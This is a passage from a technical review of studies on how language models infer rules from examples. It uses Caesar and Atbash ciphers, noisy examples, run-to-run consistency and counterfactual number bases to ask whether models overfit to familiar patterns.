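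Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, measured the contribution of prior knowledge more directly, using small models that sorted texts into categories. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged whether reviews were positive or negative with 90.4% accuracy when given no examples and 92.5% after eight correctly labelled ones, so the second score is weak evidence that it learned the task from the examples. When Krishna Kumar swapped the two labels in the examples, the model followed the swapped labels on only 52.6% of the reviews, which is close to chance. Examples helped much more when the task was to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, raising accuracy from 40.6% to 78.4%.

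A similar check would work for ciphers. A researcher could pair ten words with strings of random letters and see which rule the model writes. Since no rule fits such examples, its answer would show what it defaults to. Li and colleagues report no such test.

### Accuracy as the noise increases

The table gives the share of problems solved at each noise level. As before, the figures are averages over three runs under direct output.

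| Model | Task | No noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Caesar | 68.3% | 75.3% | 75.3% | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o | Atbash | 48.0% | 34.7% | 27.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | Keyboard | 4.7% | 3.7% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4o | List operations | 39.9% | 36.9% | 31.9% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Caesar | 50.0% | 24.3% | 15.3% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Atbash | 21.7% | 15.3% | 21.3% | 16.7% |
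| DeepSeek-V3 | Keyboard | 25.0% | 15.7% | 11.3% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | List operations | 43.1% | 40.8% | 35.3% | 30.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Caesar | 28.7% | 32.0% | 29.0% | 21.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Atbash | 6.3% | 12.7% | 13.3% | 16.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Keyboard | 0.0% | 3.7% | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | List operations | 31.3% | 28.4% | 23.5% | 19.7% |

GPT-4o's results fit the idea of apparent robustness well. When three examples in ten were wrong, its accuracy rose seven points on Caesar but fell by more than half on Atbash. With 100 problems per cipher, the rise could easily be chance, but the fall is about four times its standard error. The wrong examples were of the same kind in both tasks and left ample evidence for either rule, so the difference probably comes from the model's prior bias about which rule applies.

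DeepSeek-V3 shows the opposite pattern, losing 39 points on Caesar and only 5 on Atbash. If steady accuracy were a sign of inference, this would suggest that the model had inferred the rarer rule. But the model was familiar with shifts, since with a chain of thought it solved 84.5% of the Caesar problems without noise and 80.5% with 10% noise. Without a chain of thought, it had to work out the size of the shift before writing anything, and a single corrupted word may have been enough to make it get the size wrong. In that case, most of its failed programs should be shifts of the wrong size, but Li and colleagues don't report whether they are. At the very least, expecting the right kind of rule does not guarantee steady accuracy.

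GPT-4o-mini's results also don't fit a simple account, because its Atbash score rose from 6.3% to 16.0% as the examples got noisier. The rise is about twice its standard error, so it may be real. Noise could help by steering the model away from a method that fails anyway. For example, contradictory examples might lead the model to write a formula instead of copying letter replacements into an incomplete table. This is only a guess, and the accuracy figures are not enough to confirm it.

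The list problems give the most regular results. Each has its own rule, and the noise consists of random numbers. All three models lost roughly a third of their accuracy when noise rose from zero to 30%. Qiu and colleagues found a similar decline in their earlier study of rule induction, where one wrong example out of eight lowered performance substantially. Adding a warning about noise to the prompt recovered only part of the loss.

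More examples may help. *MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) gave models up to 2,048 examples per problem and found the models quite robust to incorrect examples. However, this result is ambiguous in the same way as the Caesar scores, because the inputs and outputs were new but the functions came from public collections of programming exercises, which the models may well have seen in training.

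### Noise that follows a familiar rule

In the arithmetic problems, the noisy examples are correct base-10 sums placed among sums in base 7, 8 or 9. In base 9, 36 + 23 is 60, but a noisy example would give 59. Such an example supports the most familiar rule for addition, whereas the random letters in a cipher problem don't support any particular rule. It can also hide a clue to the base, because base-9 numbers never contain a 9 but the noisy answer 59 does.

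DeepSeek-V3 solved fewer problems in every base when one example in ten was a decimal sum. With a chain of thought, its accuracy fell by 6 points in base 7 (from 83.5% to 77.5%), 13 points in base 8 (from 96% to 83%) and 14 points in base 9 (from 81.5% to 67.5%). Under the same conditions, it fell by 4 points on Caesar and 5.5 on Atbash. Noise that favours a familiar rule may therefore do more harm than random noise, although the tasks also differ in other ways. With 100 problems per base, the difference between the loss in base 7 and the losses in the other two bases is too small to interpret.

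GPT-4o's accuracy also fell most in base 8, from 22% to 8%, even though base 8 is the familiar one of the three. Familiarity with octal may help little when the wrong examples point to decimal, which is even more familiar.

Researchers could make the comparison fairer by exchanging the two kinds of noise, adding random wrong sums to the arithmetic problems and words enciphered with a single shift to the Atbash problems. If a few shifted words lowered accuracy on the Atbash problems more than the same number of random strings did, the likely reason would be the model's bias toward shift ciphers.

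Such a test would have to account for errors of this kind agreeing with one another. Even an ideal solver should take repeated deviations more seriously than isolated ones. In an example Li, Chen and colleagues worked out with their threshold rules, two labels at the same position break the current rule. An ideal reasoner then gives a 71% probability to a richer kind of rule and 21% to a special exception at that position, which leaves at most 8% for chance errors. Two or three decimal sums in a base-9 problem could likewise look like part of a rule. The results above involved only one such sum among ten examples, so repetition can't explain the losses.

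### The same accuracy from different problems

Accuracy can also stay the same while the solved problems change. To detect this, Li and colleagues introduced a consistency score, which is the share of problems with the same outcome, solved or unsolved, with and without noise:

consistency = (solved both times + solved neither time) ÷ all problems

In the clearest case, DeepSeek-R1 solved 65 of the 100 Atbash problems both without noise and with 10% noise, but it did not solve the same 65 each time.

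| | Solved with noise | Not solved with noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved without noise | 50 | 15 | 65 |
| Not solved without noise | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

The outcome was the same for 70 of the 100 problems (50 + 20), so the consistency score is 70%. The model lost 15 problems and gained 15 others, so its accuracy did not change. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of instability that accuracy alone would not show.

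Whether 70% is low depends on what one compares it with. If the two runs were independent, with a 65% chance of success on every problem each time, the expected score would be

0.65 × 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.35 = 54.5%.

DeepSeek-R1 was therefore more consistent than independent runs would be, but only about a third of the way from 54.5% to perfect consistency. With noise, it solved 77% of the problems it had solved before and 43% of those it had missed. Some sets of words evidently made Atbash easier to find than others.

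A consistency score needs a comparison of this kind because it depends heavily on accuracy. A model that never solves anything scores 100%, and GPT-4o-mini comes close to this on the keyboard cipher. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to harmless changes, such as a paraphrased question. The models scored 95% to 97% on a set of film reviews and gave the same answer across all 24 versions of a question 81% to 94% of the time. Based on accuracy alone, the expected figure would be 33% to 54%. That calculation, like the one behind the 54.5% above, treats every question as equally hard, so some of the difference arises because a few questions are harder than the rest.

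Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that a model's robustness depends mainly on how well it has mastered the particular task. This fits the idea of apparent robustness, since a model that had mastered shifts would give steady results on Caesar ciphers but would be no steadier on Atbash. However, they changed the questions without changing their meaning, so they did not test how models handle contradictory evidence. Accuracy also did not fully predict consistency. Two sizes of OpenAI's gpt-oss model scored within one point of each other on a set of yes-or-no questions, but the larger one was consistent on 78% of them and the smaller one on 56%.

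DeepSeek-R1's results on the list problems look quite different from its Atbash results. Its consistency on the list problems was 87.6%, compared with the 59.6% expected if the runs were independent. These problems have 250 different rules, some easy and some hard, so it isn't surprising that the model tended to solve the same ones in both runs. Noise also clearly lowered its accuracy, since it solved 25 problems only without noise and 6 only with it. On Atbash, the losses and gains were equal, so nothing indicates that noise made the task harder overall.

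### What a repeat run would show

Fifteen losses and fifteen gains could also occur if the noise had no effect and DeepSeek-R1's answers varied between runs. Running the clean problems twice would distinguish these explanations. If the two clean runs agreed on about 70% of the problems, the noisy examples would not be the cause of the instability, whereas 95% agreement would mean that noise caused most of the changes.

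Li and colleagues do not report this baseline. They could probably calculate it for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, because they ran each test in the noise table three times. Their consistency scores for those runs compare clean examples with noisy ones, not one clean run with another. They also chart how often GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 solved each list problem, but the chart combines twelve runs across all four noise levels.

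Li and colleagues tried to remove randomness by setting the temperature to 0. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and at 0 a model should always choose the most likely one. But DeepSeek tells developers that the temperature setting has no effect on its reasoning model. If that was already true when the tests were run, DeepSeek-R1 was choosing tokens partly at random in both runs.

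Even where a temperature setting of 0 takes effect, a model's answers can vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts. All of them shared the same first 102 tokens and then diverged. They differed because a server processes requests in groups, and the size of the group affects the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. That small change can affect which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely, as happens many times in a long chain of thought.

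The effect on final answers can be large. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the same questions ten times at temperature 0. It gave the same answer all ten times on 99.6% of questions about whether a path returns to its starting point, but on only 50% of college mathematics questions. Its median accuracy on the mathematics questions was 69%, close to DeepSeek-R1's 65% on Atbash. Agreement across ten runs is much stricter than agreement across two, so these percentages are not directly comparable with the consistency score, but they show that a model's answers can vary this much even when the prompt stays the same.

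Familiar rules may be less prone to this problem. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that variation between runs hardly affects tokens whose probability is close to 0 or 1, and matters most for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. A model that assigns a Caesar cipher a probability close to 1 should give much the same answer every time. If it assigns a shift and Atbash similar probabilities, small differences between runs could decide which one it writes. A high probability for a familiar rule would then make results steady with or without noise, whether or not the model had carefully checked the examples.

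### A test with unnamed ciphers

DeepSeek-R1 solved 80 of the 100 Atbash problems at least once, each time with the same rule, a reversed alphabet. A model without that concept could not have done this, so DeepSeek-R1's failures suggest that it has the concept but does not always recognize when it applies. The successes are also ambiguous, because the model may have inferred the reversal from the letters or matched a few replacements to a familiar cipher, Atbash.

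Ciphers with the same structure but no familiar name could help to tell these possibilities apart. Atbash is one of 26 reflections of the alphabet, which all have the form

x + y = c (mod 26),

where x and y are again the positions of a letter and its replacement. Atbash has c = 25. With c = 3, a and d replace each other, as do b and c, and e and z, so "chiro" becomes "bwvmp". When c is odd, the letters form 13 swapped pairs, as in Atbash, and no shift is right on more than two letters. That leaves 12 odd values besides 25. These ciphers are special cases of the Beaufort cipher, which subtracts each letter from a letter of a key, but a model is unlikely to have seen many examples with a one-letter key.

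They would also make a fairer comparison with shifts than Atbash does because, like shifts, they require the solver to find a key, and one correct letter is enough to find it. Using all 12 values would prevent a model from scoring well by always writing the same program, which would solve only about a twelfth of the problems.

Researchers could give a model shifts, Atbash and the unnamed reflections at each noise level, and run the clean problems twice. If the model did about as well on the unnamed reflections as on Atbash, it would probably be inferring the reversal from the examples. A much lower score on the unnamed reflections would suggest that its success on Atbash depends on recognising a known cipher, even if its accuracy there stayed steady under noise.

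The failed programs would also help show which familiar rule the model had used instead. Some might apply a shift, as in the "chiro" case. Others might apply Atbash, which would be wrong on every letter because x + y cannot be both 3 and 25. That would also be pattern overfitting, with Atbash as the familiar template.

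## Do models do better on the rules that are common in training text?

Familiarity can explain the gap between shifts and Atbash only if models handle common rules better than rare rules that are just as hard. Shift ciphers are a good test of this because all 25 shifts use the same procedure, but people write about some far more often than others.

### Three common shifts and 22 rare ones

The best-known version of this check is in *Embers of Autoregression*. R. Thomas McCoy and four colleagues enciphered 100 English sentences with every shift from 1 to 25 and asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, to decode them. The prompt stated the shift and gave one example, so the model did not have to find the rule. The researchers also counted how often each shift appears in C4, a large collection of web text. The most common were 1, 3 and 13, because 1 is the simplest illustration, Caesar used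 3, and rot-13 uses 13.

GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at shift 1, 76% at shift 3 and about half at shift 13. It decoded less than 3% at every other shift, including 2% at shift 2.

Difficulty cannot explain this pattern. A solver who can count back one place and three places can also count back two. If longer shifts were harder because they take more counting, GPT-4 would have done worse on a shift of 13 than on any shift from 4 to 12, but it did far better.

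Frequency doesn't fully explain the results either. Rot-13 is by far the most common shift in C4, about 60 times as common as a shift of 2, yet GPT-4 did better at shifts of 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may contain a different mix of documents than C4 does. It may also be easier to make mistakes when counting 13 places than when counting one or three.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the test to five models in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. Four of them showed a spike in accuracy at a shift of 13, although Llama 3 scored close to zero on shift ciphers overall. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so it had probably learned a more general method, but its accuracy still spiked at 13.

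The 2023 study made similar comparisons on other tasks, again asking GPT-4 for an answer without any working.

| Task | Common version | Other version | Accuracy, common | Accuracy, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join letters from a list of words | First letters | Second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Apply a formula to x | 9/5 x + 32 (Celsius to Fahrenheit) | 7/5 x + 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical | Reverse alphabetical | 80% | 32% |
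| Sort numbers | Ascending | Descending (also common) | 82% | 80% |

C4 contains about 150 times as many mentions of alphabetical order as of reverse alphabetical order, but slightly more mentions of descending order than of ascending order. GPT-4's score fell 48 points when it had to sort words in reverse alphabetical order, but barely fell when it had to sort numbers in descending order. Reversing an order is therefore not hard for GPT-4 in general, although going through the alphabet backward may be harder than comparing numbers.

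### When the common rule replaces the rare one

As with Atbash, low accuracy on a rare rule suggests pattern overfitting only if the wrong answers are what a familiar rule would produce. Pig Latin, a children's word game, is the clearest example in these studies.

Pig Latin speakers move a word's opening consonants to the end and add -ay, so "frog" becomes "ogfray", but they disagree about words that begin with a vowel. *Embers of Autoregression* searched the Pile, another large collection of text, and found 68 descriptions of Pig Latin that use -way for such words, 46 that use -ay, 26 that use -yay and 8 that use -hay. GPT-4's accuracy rose with the version's frequency, from 23% for -hay to 42% for -way, even though the prompt always specified the version and gave an example.

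One printed test sentence is "in times of crisis, art should be pragmatic", which has three words that begin with a vowel. When these words had to end in -yay, GPT-4 gave all three the more common -ay, writing "inay", "ofay" and "artay". It also turned "should" into "shouldyay" instead of "ouldshay", so it had not simply missed the instruction to use -yay. When the required ending was -hay, it wrote "inay" and "artay" but got "ofhay" right.

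This looks like substitution of a familiar rule, but the model may have copied -ay from the rest of the sentence, since every version of Pig Latin uses that ending for words that begin with a consonant. If rarity alone determined when GPT-4 substituted -ay, it should have done so most often with -say, which never occurs in the Pile. But when the researchers tried -say, GPT-4 wrote "ofsay" and "artsay" correctly. A single sentence also isn't enough to show how often the substitution happened.

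Other printed errors show less sign that GPT-4 applied the common rule. For x = 328, the rare formula gives 490.2 and the Fahrenheit formula gives 622.4, but GPT-4 answered 457.6. When asked to join the second letters of seven words, it wrote PLEEGET. The correct answer was PARTIES, and the first letters would have given AMPSFMA. When sorting words in reverse alphabetical order, it put a few in ordinary order (evergreen, exalted, flagrant), but the rest of the list runs backward. Rarity lowered accuracy in all of these tasks, but in most of them GPT-4 apparently did not switch to the common rule.

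### Familiar text can take over too

At rare shifts, GPT-4 often wrote fluent English with little connection to the input. These mistakes don't look like misapplied common shifts either, because undoing the wrong shift would leave gibberish. At shift 10, it decoded a sentence about a university professor as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. Its answers at that shift were on average 68 single-character edits away from the correct sentence, compared with about 3 for rot-13.

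McCoy and colleagues account for these answers with Bayes' rule, treating the decoded sentence as the output and the cipher text as the input:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output), the output probability, is how likely a sentence is without regard to the cipher text. It should make no difference in decoding, because only one sentence fits the cipher text and P(input | output) is zero for all the others. But a model that has barely learned the rule gives many sentences a similar P(input | output), so it outputs a famous quotation because the quotation has a high P(output).

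Output probability matters even for rot-13. The researchers took ordinary sentences and changed one word in each to a similar but unlikely word. GPT-4 decoded "a bridge of their owl" as "a bridge of their own", and across the whole set it gave the likely version more often than the correct one. This can happen even when the model is only slightly unsure of its decoding. Suppose the encoded last letter makes "owl" 1,000 times as likely as "own", but the rest of the sentence makes "own" a million times as likely as "owl". Overall, "own" is then 1,000 times as likely. GPT-4's accuracy on rot-13 fell from 51% on ordinary sentences to 13% on scrambled ones with unlikely words.

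In the Atbash test, Li and colleagues asked for the rule as a program, and a program that shifts letters is probably more common than one that reverses the alphabet. If so, a bias toward familiar rules and a bias toward familiar text would produce the same answer, which makes the results harder to interpret.

### Separating memory from counting errors

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, measured these influences separately. They enciphered seven-letter strings, ranging from real words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw", with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. When GPT-4 had to answer directly, its accuracy was zero for most shifts. When it decoded one letter at a time, its average accuracy was 32%.

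The researchers then replaced the letters with numbers, so the model had to subtract the shift from each number in a list and wrap around at 26. GPT-4's accuracy was now nearly perfect at every shift. It could evidently do the arithmetic, so its trouble came from working with letters.

Prabhakar and colleagues tested for three influences, each with its own effect on accuracy. Memory should help most at 13, the most common shift. Output probability should favour real words over nonsense. Errors in counting should build up with the number of places the model has to count. A solver can undo a shift of k by counting k places back or 26 − k places forward, so the shorter route takes

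min(k, 26 − k) steps per letter.

This is 1 for shifts of 1 and 25 and reaches its maximum at 13. As an illustration, suppose that each step goes wrong 1% of the time. A seven-letter word takes 7 steps at shift 1, 84 at shift 12 and 91 at shift 13, and the chance of getting every step right is

0.99⁷ = 93%, 0.99⁸⁴ = 43% and 0.99⁹¹ = 40%.

GPT-4's accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and rose again toward 25, but it spiked at 13, where it would have been lowest if counting errors were the only influence. In a statistical model with a separate term for each influence, all three were highly significant. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

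The spike has another possible explanation. At shifts from 20 to 23, GPT-4 sometimes counted the right number of places in the wrong direction. At a shift of 13, this mistake doesn't change the answer, because 13 places forward and 13 places back lead to the same letter. A model could therefore do unusually well on rot-13 without any special memory of it.

Comparing GPT-4's written letters with its final answers makes this explanation less likely. The table covers 100 of the most probable strings at each of two shifts.

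| Letters in the working | Final answer | Shift 4 | Shift 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | Right | 19 | 15 |
| All right | Wrong | 7 | 1 |
| Some wrong | Right | 34 | 55 |
| Some wrong | Wrong | 40 | 29 |

The working was right for 26 strings at shift 4 and only 16 at shift 13 (rot-13), as expected if more counting causes more errors. But the final answer was right for 53 strings at shift 4 and 70 at shift 13. The advantage of rot-13 therefore came from correct answers that followed faulty working, not from better counting. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could also decode the word directly from memory, but only for the common shift.

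Some of these corrections are good guesses, since a string with one wrong letter may still suggest a real word. Guessing is much less likely to work with nonsense. On 100 of the least probable strings, GPT-4 reached the right answer despite errors in its working 19 times at shift 13 (rot-13) and only once at shift 4. It can hardly have memorised those whole strings, so it must have learned something about rot-13 itself, or at least about how fragments of words look in it.

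In another test, the prompt described rot-13 but the worked example used a shift of 14. GPT-4 was right to follow the stated rule, and it did about as well as with a correct example, so the mismatch evidently had little effect. An example with random letters did no harm either, so the model may have used the example only as a guide to the format.

### A familiar rule or familiar words?

A model that has seen many words enciphered with a shift of 3 may remember the words without being any better at the shift itself. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o on 25 texts of English words and 25 of nonsense words, stating the shift each time.

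| Task | Shift 3 | Shift 6 | Shift 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode English | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decode nonsense | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encode English | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encode nonsense | 4% | 0% | 4% |

The common shift had an advantage only on English words. On nonsense, the shifts differed by at most three texts, which could easily be chance. Musawi and Lu suggest that GPT-4o had memorised what certain words look like at shift 3. The encoding results fit this explanation well, because GPT-4o wrote no working when encoding and its score at shift 3 fell from 64% on English words to 4% on nonsense.

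This does not quite agree with GPT-4's recoveries of nonsense strings at shift 13. But rot-13 is much more common than a shift of 3, and people use it for all sorts of text, so a model could have learned more of the rule from those examples.

Memorised words are unlikely to explain why models did better on Caesar than on Atbash in Li and colleagues' experiment. Many of the test words are obscure, such as "cuissard", and few people have probably ever enciphered them. The models also had to write a program, so remembering individual words would have helped them mainly to recognise the shift.

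### The gap in later models

OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was among the first reasoning models. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested a preview version on five of the earlier pairs of common and rare tasks. In every pair, it scored nearly the same on the common task as on the rare one. For example, it got 100% when joining first letters and 99.9% when joining second letters.

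Scores that close to 100% leave little room for a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 now did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. On ciphers, o1 had scored about the same with shifts of 12 and 13 on ordinary sentences, but it did better with 13 on less probable sentences. Output probability still had a large effect. Accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% on the least probable sentences to 92% on the most probable.

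OpenAI hid o1's reasoning but reported how many tokens it took. The model used far more tokens on shift 12 than on shift 13, even where its accuracy was about the same. A rare rule can thus make a model reason for longer without making it noticeably less accurate. For three of the five task pairs, however, the token counts were almost identical.

*STRATEGY-INDUCT* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026), a study of how to generate better instructions for models, provides more recent figures. It included 25 enciphered words at each of the 25 shifts, or 625 problems in all. The results below are for models that received only a short task description and reasoned step by step.

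| Model | Accuracy across all shifts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 93.6% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 98.4% |

At high effort, o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, failed on only 10 of the 625 problems, so how common a shift is could have had little effect on its accuracy. Even if all ten failures were on the 22 rare shifts, its accuracy there would be 98.2% (540 out of 550), compared with 100% on the three common ones. The same comparison for GPT-4 in 2023 gave a gap of about 50 to 80 percentage points.

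However, these were easy problems. Chen and colleagues used only the most probable strings from the earlier study by Prabhakar and colleagues, and o1 had shown no gap on easy items either. Nobody in these studies tested o3-mini on improbable strings, where the gap might reappear. o3-mini was released in January 2025, so the strongest models of late 2026 presumably do at least as well.

For models not trained to reason at length, Chen and colleagues found that better instructions helped most on the less common shifts. Their method raised Llama 3.1 405B's score from 44.2% to 61.4%. They think the instructions helped models handle letters that wrap around the end of the alphabet. This fits a model that has learned roughly what a shift is but carries out rare shifts less reliably.

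### Which shift does a model expect?

These experiments all stated the shift, so they measured how well a model carries out a rule. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, looked at what a model expects before it has any evidence. They made 200 strings of random letters, told three small models that each string was text in a Caesar cipher, and asked for the shift as a number from 0 to 25. A random string stays just as random after any shift, so it gives no reason to prefer one answer.

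For each string, the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to every possible answer. They expressed these as log-ratios, which compare each answer with one fixed answer, and assumed that the results for string i, written yᵢ, equal a fixed preference u plus random variation. Their estimate of u is the value that minimises

(1/2σ²) Σ |yᵢ − u|² + (τ/2) |u|²,

where σ² is the amount of variation between strings. The second term, with a strength τ that the researchers set to 1, pulls the estimate slightly toward equal preferences. Setting the derivative to zero gives

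u = m / (m + τσ²) × (average of the yᵢ),

where m is the number of strings. With 200 strings, the fraction is close to 1 unless the answers vary enormously. The recovered prior is therefore close to the model's average answer to a meaningless question, measured on a log scale.

All three models clearly favoured some shifts over others. Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 and 4 billion parameters, favoured a few shifts, particularly low ones. The larger one concentrated on a single shift, which Cheng and colleagues tentatively connect with Caesar's use of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to high shifts. If each model had simply learned how common the shifts are on the web, the three would probably agree more closely.

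The preferences may also have little to do with ciphers, since the answer is a number and a model might favour 3 over 17 in reply to many other questions. Asking the model for a number from 0 to 25 in an unrelated context would give a baseline to subtract.

An uneven prior is also not a mistake in itself. Random strings are consistent with every shift, so this test does not show whether a model would keep its first guess when the evidence contradicts it, as in the "chiro" case.

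The prompt also names the Caesar cipher, so the result shows a preference among shifts, not for shifts over other kinds of rule. The decoding experiments have the same limit because they specified which shift to undo. None of them measured whether a model given an unknown cipher is more likely to treat it as a shift than as Atbash, and the corpus counts cover shifts but not Atbash.

A small change to Cheng and colleagues' method would fill this gap. Researchers could remove the word "Caesar" from the task description and ask the model which of several named ciphers produced the text. Random letters fit a shift, Atbash and the keyboard cipher equally well, so a strong preference for "Caesar" would directly measure the prior assumed in accounts of pattern overfitting. Researchers could then give the same models real Atbash pairs and see whether those with the strongest preference are also the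 slowest to abandon that preference.

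## Does the fault lie in finding the rule or in carrying it out?

When a model decodes a text wrongly, it may have settled on the wrong rule or slipped while using the right one. Only the choice of a wrong rule can be pattern overfitting. Leaving out lucky guesses, the two steps combine like this:

share of correct answers = share of problems where the model finds the rule × share of those where it applies the rule correctly.

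A model could score 25% because it finds every rule but applies only a quarter of them correctly, or because it finds only a quarter of the rules but applies all of those correctly. Researchers can tell these apart by stating the rule and having the model apply it, or by asking the model to write the rule as a program and having a computer run it.

### Stating the rule

*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) stated the rule to the model. The paper introduced the counterfactual tasks from which Li and colleagues took their arithmetic problems. It changed one convention in each of 11 ordinary tasks and kept the procedure the same. Lists in a Python-like language began at position 1 instead of 0, knights and bishops swapped places on the chessboard, and two-digit addition moved from base 10 to base 8, 9, 11 or 16. A model with a general method for addition should do about equally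 well in every base.

The four models, including GPT-4, generally did much worse under the changed conventions. In arithmetic, some scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples narrowed the gap, but the gains levelled off before the gap closed.

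A low score could mean that the model had ignored the stated base. To check this, Wu and colleagues used the same wording to ask for the next whole number after a given one. In base 9, 20 comes after 18, but a model still working in base 10 would answer 19. GPT-4 usually passed such checks and still did badly on the tasks, so it had probably interpreted the instruction correctly. But the check is much easier than the task, and a model that passes it can still slip back into base 10 halfway through a sum.

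Wu and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the default version of a task, which is close to how Li and colleagues use the term. Li and colleagues also cite Wu and colleagues' study as consistent with their results. But the models in that study were told which base to use and failed to apply it, so the study doesn't show that a model would fail to recognise base 9 from examples.

### Letting a computer run the rule

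*Inductive or Deductive?* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reused several of these tasks and tested the two steps separately. In one version, the model received the rule and had to answer. In another, it received eight examples and had to answer without being told the rule. In a third version, called SolverLearner, it received the eight examples and wrote a function, which Python then ran. These are GPT-4's results for addition.

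| Base | Rule stated, model answers | Examples only, model answers | Examples only, model writes a function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.0% | 25.5% | 100% |
| 9 | 69.7% | 26.8% | 100% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 54.5% | 100% |
| 11 | 55.1% | 26.4% | 100% |
| 16 | 81.9% | 43.1% | 100% |

GPT-4 also scored 100% with this method on unusual word orders, altered compass directions and three ciphers. Cheng, Yang and colleagues conclude that applying rules is harder for language models than finding them, while Li and colleagues emphasize the opposite.

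They support this with a test in which the model didn't have to find the rule. They gave GPT-3.5 a correct program for each base and asked it to predict the program's output. GPT-3.5 was right 93% of the time in base 10 but only 20% in base 9 and 15% in base 11.

The formula at the start of this section does not fit GPT-4's results. In base 9, GPT-4 answered 26.8% of the questions correctly from examples and 69.7% when it was told the base. Dividing the first figure by the second suggests that it found the base 38% of the time, yet the function it gave was correct. GPT-4 apparently worked out the base less carefully when it had to answer immediately. Even in base 10, it answered only 54.5% correctly from examples, perhaps because it was told that the base was unknown and so expected an unusual one.

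The near-perfect scores also come mainly from GPT-4. Claude 3 Sonnet's functions scored 100% in bases 10 and 16, 9.5% in base 11 and zero in bases 8 and 9. When given the base, Claude answered 71% of the base-8 questions correctly, so its main difficulty there was finding the rule. GPT-3.5's functions were also perfect only in bases 10 and 16. These results look much more like those of Li and colleagues.

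### Why the two studies disagree

The sharpest conflict is between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models that wrote functions for addition in base 9.

| | Cheng, Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | GPT-4o |
| Bases | 8, 9, 10, 11, 16 | 7, 8, 9 |
| Correct examples | 8 | 10 |
| Warning about wrong examples | No | Apparently yes |
| Sums chosen to reveal the base | Yes | Yes |
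| Prompt mentions an unknown base | Yes | Apparently not |
| Score in base 9 | 100% | 3% |

Several of these differences explain little. Both studies used bases 8 and 9, so the choice of bases is not the cause. Wrong examples don't explain GPT-4o's 3%, because that score comes from problems without them, although the warning may have lowered it somewhat. Forced carrying is not much of a difference either, because Cheng, Yang and colleagues chose sums whose results differ between bases, which has much the same effect.

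The scores measure slightly different things. Most of the function scores in the earlier study are exactly 0% or 100%, which suggests that each comes from a single function run on all the test questions. In that case, GPT-4's 100% in base 9 reflects one success, while GPT-4o's 3% is a success rate across 100 separate problems. Luck is still a poor explanation for GPT-4's success, because if it had succeeded only as often as GPT-4o did (22% in base 8 and 3% in base 9), it would have written correct functions for both bases less than 1% of the time.

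The choice of model matters, since DeepSeek-V3 solved most of the problems that GPT-4o failed. But it would be surprising if GPT-4o were so much worse at this than its predecessor.

That leaves the prompt, which is probably the main reason. Cheng, Yang and colleagues told the model that it had to add two numbers "the base of which is unknown" and asked it to determine the base. This reduces the search to a single number. In their example, 76 + 76 is 174, and the units column alone gives the answer:

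6 + 6 = 4 + b, so b = 8.

The same step works on the base-9 problem that GPT-4o or another model failed in the study by Li and colleagues. In that problem, 38 + 14 = 53, so 8 + 4 = 3 + b and b is 9. A solver who knows that only the base is missing can find it from one such example.

Li and colleagues print only the version of their prompt for lists of numbers, in which they ask for a rule that maps inputs to outputs without specifying what kind. The failed arithmetic answers suggest that the prompt for sums was just as open. In the base-7 answer, the model first tests ordinary addition and only then raises "the possibility that the numbers are in base 8". It probably wouldn't have introduced the idea that way if the prompt had said the base was unknown.

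Cheng, Yang and colleagues say that the arithmetic task would become "overwhelmingly complex" if the search were not limited to finding a base. So the two studies are compatible, since GPT-4 could pick the right base when the prompt mentioned bases, while GPT-4o mostly failed when it didn't. Pattern overfitting would appear mainly in the second case, where a model can settle on octal or "add 10" without considering base 9. Adding the sentence about an unknown base to Li and colleagues' problems would test this, but neither study reports doing so.

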